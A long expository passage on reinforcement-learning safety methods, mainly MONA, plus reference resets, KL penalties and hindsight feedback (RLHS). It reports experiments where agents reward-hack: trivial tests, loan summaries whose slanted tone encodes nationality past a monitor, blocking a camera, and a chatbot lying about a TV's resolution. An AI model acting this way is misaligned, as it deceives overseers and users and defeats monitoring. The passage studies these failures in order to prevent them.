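Developers reset the reference because a fixed one can hold back learning. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a small language model on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles over eight successive runs. The KL penalty gradually came to dominate the objective, and the policy changed less and less. The researchers therefore reset the reference to a recent snapshot several times, usually when test results got worse or stopped improving. Scores began to rise again after the first reset. The finished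 model beat its starting point by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

Huang and colleagues also treat resets as an advantage. They prove that RL with a fixed reference can make the best answers extremely rare early in training, even while the average reward rises, and that recovery can then take exponentially many steps. Strong penalties combined with resets avoid this and still reach the highest possible reward. That is desirable if the reward is what people want, but if it is only a proxy, the procedure leads to the policy the penalty was meant to rule out.

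Resetting the reference model has worked better in experiments with imperfect rewards than this theory suggests. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to summarise online posts, using a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. Pythia 1B's summaries beat reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference model and 78.1% of the time with resets. Two of the other models also improved by a wide margin, while the fourth got slightly worse, from 82.5% to 82.0%.

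Simply weakening the penalty didn't produce the same improvement, although in theory it leads to the same best policy. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets steers the agent toward answers whose scores don't change sharply when the answer changes slightly, and that the reward model is more accurate on such answers. In a second set of tests, on following general instructions, resets beat a fixed reference only for the smallest of three models, with a win rate of 17.4% against 16.9%. For the largest, resets reduced the win rate from 52.8% to 49.2%. These tests measure average quality, so they provide little evidence about whether resets make rare disasters more likely.

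*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, is more cautious. It describes runs in which the reward keeps rising while the agent drifts from the reference and gets worse at tasks outside its training. The guide says that updating the reference can be one remedy, but that this changes what the KL divergence means. If the reference is there to tie the agent to the original model, it recommends keeping the reference fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

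Developers could also use resets without giving up the original limit. Ten rounds with β = 2 lead to the same best policy as one round with β = 0.2, so developers who choose the number of rounds in advance can strengthen the penalty to match. They can also keep measuring the agent's divergence from the first base policy and stop when it reaches the total they planned to allow. Neither precaution works if they add another round whenever progress slows.

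### Machine-written text in the baseline

A baseline can drift from one model to the next even if developers never reset it during training, as happened with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through RL without first imitating example answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1's first round of supervised fine-tuning included reasoning by R1-Zero that people had filtered and corrected. After a round of RL, the resulting model generated about 600,000 more examples for another round of fine-tuning. A penalty for diverging from a model trained this way would keep an agent close to text partly shaped by earlier RL.

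Text from the open web is also becoming less purely human. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly one in four web pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had risen by about 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. These figures cover web pages, not the filtered datasets developers use for training, but they suggest that a model trained on recent web text is a less reliable guide to what people do.

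AI-written text in the baseline model's training data can greatly weaken a divergence penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write a certain kind of plan one time in a million, while AI systems write it one time in 100. If the baseline is trained only on human text, the penalty for producing the plan every time is about 13.8 nats. If a quarter of the training text comes from AI systems, and nothing in the context shows who is writing, the baseline gives the plan a probability of about 0.25%, and the penalty falls to about 6 nats.

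This doesn't necessarily make the baseline more dangerous. AI systems may write more carefully than the average person on the internet, and people check and edit much of what they produce. But if the penalty is meant to keep agents close to behaviour that people understand from their own experience, it becomes less effective as AI-written text accumulates. Developers can reduce the problem by using older text or records of work by known people, but they would have less data and no examples of recent tasks.

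### Reasoning that drifts from readable English

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers can read it to check how a model reached its plan. When RL rewards only a correct final answer, the wording of the reasoning matters only if it helps the model reach that answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, while the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

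In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that RL with automatically checked answers puts no limit on how far a model's language can drift, while supervised fine-tuning does. In their experiments, the drift appeared when models trained on new kinds of reasoning tasks that the base model couldn't do. This is a problem for conservatism, because people are also least able to judge a plan without an explanation when the task is new.

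Sullivan and Koller also prove that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. The loss may be small, however. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's researchers as reporting only "a slight degradation" in performance. But that reward was aimed at language mixing, and a model can write entirely in English and still use words in ways no reader would understand.

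Resetting the reference after the language has drifted makes the problem harder to fix. The new reference assigns high probability to the strange wording, so the penalty no longer discourages it. The penalty would instead discourage a return to plain English, which would now count as divergence.

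## Rewarding each step by foresighted approval

Imitation, quantilizing and divergence penalties measure only how likely people are to produce a plan. MONA instead rewards each step for its immediate result and for how much an overseer expects it to help later. A sensible step can therefore earn a reward even if nobody would have thought of it.

### From approval-directed agents to process supervision

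In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. Hugh, the human in his imitation game, oversees Arthur, the AI system. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur therefore acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, which limits him to the ability of the weaker one, but Christiano expects mistakes in the set-up to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too, but doesn't start working against him.

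Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake as well as which action is best. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

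Process supervision, a related idea, rewards the individual steps of a piece of work, such as the lines of a mathematical solution, as well as or instead of the result. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the proposal to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and cite further work by Lightman and colleagues (2023). On Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, the MONA co-author David Lindner says that some researchers originally used the term for exactly what MONA does. The term now usually means giving feedback on each step while still training the agent to maximise the sum of all the rewards.

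Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already written a somewhat sceptical account of the original idea, *Thoughts on process-based supervision*. When the MONA paper came out, he questioned whether it differed from what he had described. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that the idea was the same and had probably reached him through Christiano and Uesato. He saw the paper's contribution as stating the idea rigorously, separating it from the newer meaning of process supervision, and testing it. Because the idea is the same, doubts about the older proposal also apply to MONA.

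### Why rewarding each step is not enough

The two meanings of process supervision differ in whether later rewards flow back to earlier steps. Ordinary RL adds the expected later rewards to each action's immediate reward. MONA replaces them with the overseer's forecast, called non-myopic approval, and at step i it favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval.

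In January, the employee from the earlier example could either ask the manager for easy targets or spend the time planning the year's sales. The overseer sees some value in talking to the manager but thinks planning will help more. The numbers below are invented.

| | Ask for easy targets | Plan the year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 |
| Overseer's approval | 1 | 5 |
| Reward in December | 10 | 4 |
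| Total under ordinary RL without approval | 10 | 4 |
| Total with approval, if later rewards flow back | 11 | 9 |
| Total under MONA | 1 | 5 |

Adding approval to ordinary RL narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the overseer prefers planning by only 4 points and the December bonus gives the conversation a 6-point advantage. A preference of more than 6 points would be enough, but an overseer who hasn't noticed the hack has no reason to express one. Farquhar and colleagues say this kind of training encourages a process that both looks good and earns a high reward, which can make the hack harder to detect. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

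For MONA to work, the overseer only has to see less value in the hack than in the honest alternative, and doesn't have to recognise it as a hack. But if the overseer gave both actions an approval of 3, the agent would have no reason from MONA to prefer either and would do whatever it was already inclined to do.

Developers can add MONA to a standard RL system with a small change. They let the agent act for a whole episode and record what it does. They then split the record into one-step episodes (50 of them for a 50-step episode), add the approval to each step's reward, and make the usual update, which raises the probability of actions that did well.

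The agent can still carry out long plans. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, a MONA agent can learn to spend a week preparing for a task if the overseer sees why each step is useful. Training doesn't teach it to take steps whose only benefit is a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

### What the theorems show

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. The diagram includes the agent's decision and its utilities, which are the quantities the agent is trained to increase with that decision. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a utility. Roughly, this means the agent could get a higher utility if it could control that thing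 directly.

Under ordinary RL, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state affects a reward, and all these rewards count as utilities when the agent chooses the action. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and reward from the current step onward. In the employee's case, the January conversation affects the sales targets, which affect the December bonus.

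Under MONA, the January action's only utilities are January's immediate reward and January's approval. The conversation still affects the December bonus, but the bonus is no longer a utility for that action. By the theorem, a MONA agent has a control incentive over the current step's state and its two rewards, but not over any later state or reward.

The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the diagram. It depends on the assumption that no arrow leads from later events to the approval. The overseer therefore has to give approval in advance, since waiting to see what happened before giving a score would add that arrow and restore the incentive. The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself.

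Another theorem shows that short-sighted training need not reduce performance. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that any policy can expect from state s onward. If the approval for each action equals the expected V* of the state it leads to, then the MONA reward is the action's immediate reward plus the highest expected total that could follow. An agent that maximises this reward at every step has an optimal policy.

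"Optimal" here refers to the reward as the designers wrote it. If the best way to earn that reward is a hack, an optimal overseer will approve of the hack's first step. In the January example, this overseer would give an approval of 10 to the conversation and 4 to planning, so MONA would choose the same action as ordinary RL. The theorem is therefore reassuring about what MONA can achieve, but not about its safety.

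A more modest result allows the expert to be far from optimal. The approval for an action is the total reward that the expert would expect to earn after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA policy then does at least as well as the expert from every state. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 6 to the expert and another leads to a state worth 8, with no immediate reward for either, and the expert chooses each half the time. The expert, or a perfect imitator, averages 7. MONA always chooses the second action, which would be worth 8 if the expert then took over. MONA also chooses the action with the highest approval at every later step, so it earns at least 8.

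This guarantee also concerns the reward as written, and it requires accurate values, which can favour a hack. Once the manager has agreed to easy targets, even an honest expert doing ordinary work will collect the larger bonus in December, so the expert's true value for the January conversation is high. MONA avoids the hack only if the overseer fails to predict that bonus, or predicts it and disapproves. The approval needed for good performance can differ from the approval needed to prevent hacking, and none of these theorems guarantees both results.

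### Writing tests and judging loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary RL with MONA on two tasks for language models, each with two steps. Both methods used the same feedback on each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first.

In the coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten test cases for a short programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers trained it on 649 problems, with ten random seeds for each method, and evaluated it on another 500. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. The program's reward was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This reward counted ten times as much as the grade for the tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room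 for improvement through training.

An agent can hack this task by writing tests that are correct but trivial. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its only test used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The shorter program also avoided about 0.016 points of length penalty. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent's programs returned a constant.

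The ordinary RL agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality held-out tests. The agents already differed before the hack became obvious. When both faced a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word, the ordinary RL agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

Filan asks why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since they were correct and the easiest to write, and the grader's instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. Lindner thinks the main reason is probably that the grader seems to have given more thorough tests higher scores anyway. The researchers didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, but Lindner expects that MONA still wouldn't have learned the hack, because nothing would have pushed the model toward it. The experiment shows that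 MONA removes a strong pressure to write bad tests, but the good tests may be partly due to how the grader scored thoroughness.

The loan task used synthetic applications. The applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The designers wanted an agent that ignored nationality. In the first step, the agent summarised an application, and a monitoring model penalised any reference to nationality. In the second, the agent saw only its summary and accepted or rejected the application. It earned 1 point for a "correct" decision and lost 1 otherwise. Relying on cash flow alone would earn 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points on average.

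Over five seeds for each method, the MONA agents earned about 0.4 points, and the ordinary RL agents earned more than should have been possible without using nationality. The monitor's penalties for both averaged below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary RL agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed. The ordinary RL agents' decisions therefore depended on nationality, even though the monitor had barely penalized them.

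This doesn't prove that the monitor's penalty taught the agent to avoid detection. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention it, and the results were otherwise similar. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The result is still a reason for caution when a monitor flags nothing.

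Stronger training might also weaken MONA's result on this task. Filan notes the second step still earns a reward for using any trace of nationality left in the summary. MONA gives the first step no incentive to leave such a trace, but it doesn't stop the second step from exploiting one. Lindner suspects the training may not have been strong enough to find these traces, and says harder optimisation might find them.

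### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox, a simple game on a four-by-four grid, tests longer plans. The agent has 50 moves to push a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in one box, but it can use a box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes into the hole. If this takes 15 extra moves, the agent gains 1 more point and loses only 0.15.

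Google DeepMind researchers trained neural networks on this game with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, with ten trials per method. They based the approval on the values of a policy that plays as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data DeepMind released. The ordinary RL agents hacked the game 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agents never hacked it and played as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat the original runs in full, so these numbers are not an independent replication.

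This is a best case for MONA because the approval is perfect: the overseer already knows how to solve the task properly. The approval might also have helped only by steering the agent away from the hack before the agent discovered it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always hacked the game. In all three trials, the agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it had needed from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behaviour training reinforces, not just which behaviour the agent tries.

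The researchers also tried a comparison in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to training difficulties and left the task out of their main results. The three reported tasks are therefore ones where ordinary RL does learn a hack, so they provide little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

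### How long a step should be

MONA's protection depends on what counts as a step. In the coding task, writing the tests was one step and writing the program was another. If the two had counted as a single step, writing trivial tests and then a trivial program would have been a single-step hack, and MONA would have rewarded it as ordinary RL did.

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make a step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. Lindner similarly tells Filan that designers should use the largest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He adds that RLHF is already a kind of MONA, because developers typically optimise a single response at a time. With a research agent, developers might judge its approach after an hour of work instead of judging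 the result after a day. A faster or more capable agent can do more damage in an hour, so its steps would have to be shorter.

Developers can also keep the steps short and let rewards count over several of them. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. Leaving out the discount factor, the agent maximises the expected value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … (M immediate rewards in all) + the approval for what comes after

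M-step myopia is MONA when M = 1 and ordinary RL when M covers the whole episode. A discount factor also makes an agent more short-sighted, but it never cuts off distant rewards completely. With a factor of 0.9, a hack that yields 100 points 20 steps later still adds about 12 points to the agent's objective. Under M-step myopia with M = 10, it adds nothing directly.

When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the agent's horizon can still affect its actions indirectly. Suppose each step is a month and M is 2. An action in January gets credit for February's reward, which depends on how the agent behaves in February. That behaviour was trained partly on March's reward, so March's reward can influence January's choice even though it lies beyond January's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this effect hard to predict but think it is probably less dangerous than optimising the whole episode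 directly.

In Camera Dropbox, lengthening the horizon helped the agent complete the task when the approval was missing or noisy, but it also made hacking more likely. In a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, the hack took more moves, so the agent could have a longer horizon without learning it. A designer who knew the length of the shortest hack could choose the horizon to suit, but in practice nobody knows this in advance, so the designer has to guess cautiously.

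A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return, either. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards like these would produce that result:

| | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

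The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. A three-step agent would take the upper path again. The one-step agent chose the best path only because the action with the best immediate reward happened to lead to the best outcome.

An agent can also stumble on a hack in the same way. If the first part of a ten-step hack happens to score well within a horizon of three steps, the agent may learn that part for its own sake, then find the rest once it is close enough to the end. So nobody can prove that a horizon of M steps rules out all hacks longer than M. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because plans that look good in the end but are harmful are hard to find by chance.

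### Hacks that MONA does not prevent

MONA still rewards hacks that fit within a single step. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the general problem. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty on length. Such hacks are easier to catch than multi-step ones only if designers keep the steps small.

Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will disappear. A model may bring goals or habits from earlier training, and it can plan toward those goals over many steps whether or not RL rewards the plan. Filan distinguishes bad behaviour that training rewards from bad behaviour that a model starts with and conceals, and Lindner agrees that the MONA paper is mostly about the first kind. If a deceptive model takes only steps that the overseer likes, MONA creates no incentive for it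 to change.

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo questions whether short-sighted training removes even the incentive. To approve a step, an overseer has to imagine where it will lead, and can misjudge what they imagine. In Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves it, foreseeing that the book will sell well but not that it will be pro-AI propaganda. MONA then rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan, even though the overseer followed the rules and approved the step in advance.

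Lindner accepts that a policy like this could be optimal under MONA, but replies that training is unlikely to find it, because training improves a model by small changes that the overseer rewards at the time. A model that already planned far ahead might exploit the overseer's forecasts, but an ordinary model would have to learn this gradually, and its early attempts would probably look odd or useless.

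Filan answers with an example where small changes are enough. An AI system that develops chemicals happens to make one that is slightly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer predicts they will like it after trying it, and so approves of it now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions, and each gets a little more approval than the last. Filan admits the story is unrealistic, but Lindner has no argument that it couldn't happen. Lindner says the overseer has let the future reward influence the approval by predicting their own later rating without asking whether they should want it.

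According to Filan, the danger arises when an overseer foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but doesn't understand how the agent will get it, and so approves the step. In the January example, this overseer would correctly predict a large bonus, assume that it reflected good sales, and give the conversation an approval of 10. An overseer who didn't foresee the reward would have no reason to favour the step, and one who foresaw it and understood the method could reject the step.

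Lindner thinks this combination is rare, because someone who can predict a result well will usually also see how it comes about. Filan's best counterexample is delegation, where an AI system might propose hiring a company or running another program to reach a target. The overseer can check that the target is the right one and can reasonably expect the company or program to reach it, but can't foresee how. Lindner concedes that approving such a step rewards the expected outcome in advance, and that he has no general way to prevent this.

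Delegation is common enough to make this a serious objection. The main experiments with language models don't test it, because the models that graded the first step checked only the tests or the summary and didn't forecast the reward for the second step.

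## What the approval is allowed to depend on

MONA protects against multi-step hacks only if the approval for a step doesn't depend on what happens later. Otherwise, the overseer can put as much effort as they like into forecasting the step's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues suggest basing approval on ratings from people, a hand-written rule, a reward model, or a language model that checks each step against written principles. They also mention entire research projects, and prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. The agent may also explain why its action is a good idea, although this gives it more room to mislead the overseer within a single step.

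The restriction rules out some shortcuts. For example, a developer who wants feedback on every line of a mathematical solution could have a model finish the solution many times from each line, then score the line by how often the final answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues exclude rewards like this, which are calculated from later results. If a dishonest step tends to lead to a high final score, the method rates it highly without anyone seeing why.

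Letting approval depend on an action's immediate result may be harmless. In the online discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' announcement of MONA, a commenter recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the screen that follows each action. An overseer who had carelessly approved a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link instead of "Book" would then notice the mistake at once. Each step becomes slightly longer, but the overseer still doesn't see how the task ends, so the change gives up little protection.

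### Six ways to construct the approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct the approval, roughly in order from safest to least safe. To compare them, suppose an AI agent does the employee's job from the earlier example and a sales director oversees it. An ordinary year earns a December bonus of 4. In January the agent can take one of three unusual actions, with invented pay-offs:

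- It can ask the manager for easy targets. Ordinary work then earns 10.
- It can ask for permission to edit the sales records. This earns 12 if someone inflates the figures in December, and makes no difference otherwise.
- It can start writing personal letters to 5,000 former customers. This earns 8 through genuine sales, but only if someone writes nearly all of them.

In the safest version, the director predicts how they would finish the year themselves and approves an action only if it would help them do that. They have no use for edit access, because they would never inflate the figures. Easy targets wouldn't help them sell anything, so a director who cares about sales gives that conversation little credit. But the letters also get little credit, because the director could never write 5,000 of them. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too restrictive, since people can often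 judge a plan that they couldn't devise or carry out.

The director can instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing its later actions. The letters then get high approval, because the director understands why they should work and knows that the agent can write them. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.

The director can allow even more strategies by consulting a better forecaster, such as a prediction market on the December bonus. Traders who know about the conversation with the manager will push the forecast up to 10, and they have no reason to mention that the targets are unfair. If the director approves whatever raises the forecast, the agent gets credit for the hack.

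The remaining constructions use outcomes. The director can finish the year themselves in a realistic simulator and use the resulting bonus as the approval. Edit access gains nothing, because the director doesn't inflate the figures, but easy targets earn 10, because the director completes that hack just by doing ordinary work. If the agent finishes the simulated year instead, it can complete both hacks. The only hacks that go unrewarded are those the simulator fails to model, such as a conversation with a simulated manager who never changes the targets. Finally, the director can wait until the real December and use the actual bonus, which gives the same result as ordinary RL.

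In the table, "low" means that the action gets no more approval than ordinary work.

| How the director sets the approval | Easy targets | Edit access | 5,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the year | Low | Low | Low |
| Predicts the result if the agent continues | Low | Low | High |
| Accepts a prediction market's forecast | High | High | High |
| Finishes the year in a simulator | High | Low | Low |
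| Lets the agent finish it in a simulator | High | High | High |
| Waits for the real result | High | High | High |

The order of safety is only approximate. In this example, a director who finishes the year in a simulator rejects edit access, while a prediction market might reward that access if traders expect the agent to use it.

Farquhar and colleagues have become more cautious about powerful forecasters. Their January 2025 announcement of MONA listed prediction markets among the permitted sources of approval. Three months later, they wrote that a person must not use a highly accurate simulator or prediction market to foresee an outcome and then rate it, since this would restore the incentive for multi-step hacks. Approval should reward only routes to success that a trusted person can imagine and endorse. In the example, a director could still ask the traders why they expect a larger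 bonus, and reject the conversation after hearing their answer.

Another commenter on the announcement suggests a way to get AI help without relying on a forecast alone. Copies of the agent debate which of two possible next steps is better, and a human rater decides. The rater prefers several steps they can follow to a single leap they can't follow, even a correct one. A model trained to imitate the rater then provides the approval. This works only if the debaters can't easily fool the rater, which the commenter thinks is fairly safe to assume for systems that are not yet superhuman and that write less than a million tokens of reasoning.

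### When a frozen model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on simulated outcomes in their loan task. They gave each of the agent's summaries to a frozen model (one that doesn't change during training), which accepted or rejected the application. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent therefore had nothing to gain from secretly coordinating with its later self, because a different model made the decision that determined the approval.

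The agent hacked the task anyway. It learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the tone swayed the frozen model. The researchers again changed only the nationality in the applications and found that the decisions depended on it.

Agents trained with ordinary RL had used tone in a similar way. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. If the application described her as Welsh, which in this data meant that "accept" was correct, the agent wrote in its summary that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. If it described her as English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. Neither summary mentioned her nationality.

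The frozen model's decisions reward this kind of slant. If slanted summaries led the model to the "correct" decision a hypothetical 90% of the time, the average approval would be 0.8, twice what it is with cash flow alone.

Farquhar and colleagues describe this as multi-step hacking, but an analysis in their appendix makes the label debatable. They measure what share of an agent's reward disappears when a frozen model makes the decision in its place. For ordinary RL agents, that share was low early in training and then rose. They conclude that these agents first learned to exploit the habits of an untrained reader, which they call a single-step hack, and later learned a code that their own trained second step could read better than an untrained reader could. Approval from a frozen model removes the incentive to develop such a code, but the agent still gains by slanting its summaries for whoever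 reads them next. It would have the same incentive to influence an overseer who read the summaries and finished the task.

### Noisy and learned approval

Real overseers make mistakes even when they don't look at outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues studied this in Camera Dropbox, the grid game in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. They added normally distributed random errors with a mean of zero to the perfect approval from their main experiment.

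As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. This makes sense because being one move closer to the goal is worth only 0.01 points, and an error with a standard deviation of 0.9 hides such small differences. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. Very noisy approval from an overseer can be less safe than none, since the agent was better at avoiding the hack with no approval.

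Random errors are a fairly mild test, since they don't favour the hack over honest play. On Filan's podcast, Lindner says he expects the honest strategy to get a somewhat higher rating even from an imperfect judge, because preparations for a hack usually look odd. If so, errors that vary from one rating to the next should largely cancel out over many episodes. An overseer who was consistently impressed by the first step of a hack would do more damage, because that error wouldn't cancel out.

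In these tests, the approval was still based on a perfect solution to the game. Heath, an independent researcher, also tried an overseer that learned from examples. This overseer consisted of two simple statistical models that took the time, the state of the board and the agent's action as inputs. One estimated the probability that the agent would play as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it would hack the game. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with a 60% chance of leading to intended play and a 10% chance of leading to a hack would get an approval of 0.5.

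The best learned overseer produced an agent that never hacked the game but played as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The agent's average true return was −0.363. An agent that wanders until its 50 moves run out gets −0.5, so this one probably ran out of moves in most episodes.

Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the lack of hacking may reflect weakness rather than safety. Heath's agents trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, while the DeepMind runs that produced the 99.9% lasted about a million, so the gap could be due to the short training as much as to the learned approval. With more training, the agent might have learned to play properly or to hack. Most results also come from a single run.

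Heath's design also assumes that someone can label the hacks in the examples the overseer learns from, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can. If those examples counted hacks as successes, the overseer would probably approve of them.

Heath's study appears to be the only published follow-up experiment on MONA, and it didn't test approval based on simulated outcomes. MONA doesn't seem to have been tested on language models again, so the evidence for them still comes from the two original two-step tasks.

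### Foresight or hindsight

An overseer who judges an action before seeing its results has to predict them, and the agent may be able to distort that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *RLHS* that feedback should come after the overseer has seen the consequences. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates those consequences.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. If customers rate the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can earn a high rating by claiming one of the televisions is 8K. With RLHS, the customer first makes a simulated purchase. Another model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television meets the customer's needs, and the customer gives a rating only after that.

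The model that simulates the outcome must not have access to the chatbot's claims. Its predictions about the television may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot skew them in its own favor. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the method can work even if the chatbot's own model simulates the outcomes.

They also calculate how far ahead the simulation needs to look. If it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is off by at most

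γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total can reach 10, and the maximum error is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The bound covers only the error from stopping the simulation early, not mistakes in the simulation itself.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise customers on products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot had the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A large Llama model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. A customer who bought nothing got a true utility of 0, and one whose purchase didn't meet the requirement got −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer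 who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 got about 0.67.

With immediate feedback, the customers' average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility was −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the true utility to 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, the true utility was still 0.12.

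The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy a product and again after buyers had learned whether it met their needs. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
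| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were about equal, even though one was misleading them. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can exploit people's foresight, at least when it knows facts that they can't check. MONA has the same problem, since a MONA agent also earns approval by making its current step look good.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues are addressing sycophancy, a single-step hack in which a chatbot says what people want to hear. They argue that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step hacks instead, citing the frozen-model experiment as an example. They think it would be safer for future superhuman systems to keep foresight feedback and tackle single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight.

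The effect of basing approval on outcomes depends mainly on whether the outcome reveals the harm. When the television arrives, the customer can see that it isn't 8K. In the loan task, the decision matches the label, so the hack looks like a success. An overseer who saw only that result would have no reason to lower the rating. Similarly, a director who saw the large December bonus would be more likely to approve of January's conversation.

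So hindsight feedback better prevents an agent from raising false hopes about its current action, while foresight feedback better prevents it from arranging results that will later look good. Neither paper tests its method on the other's problem. The shopping task involves one purchase with an obvious result, which leaves little room for a long scheme. Liang and colleagues say that more complex, multi-stage situations would need more adaptive simulations. In the frozen-model experiment, a numerical reward set the approval directly, whereas in RLHS a person could look at the outcome and object to it. Someone might well object on seeing that two applicants with identical finances had received different decisions.

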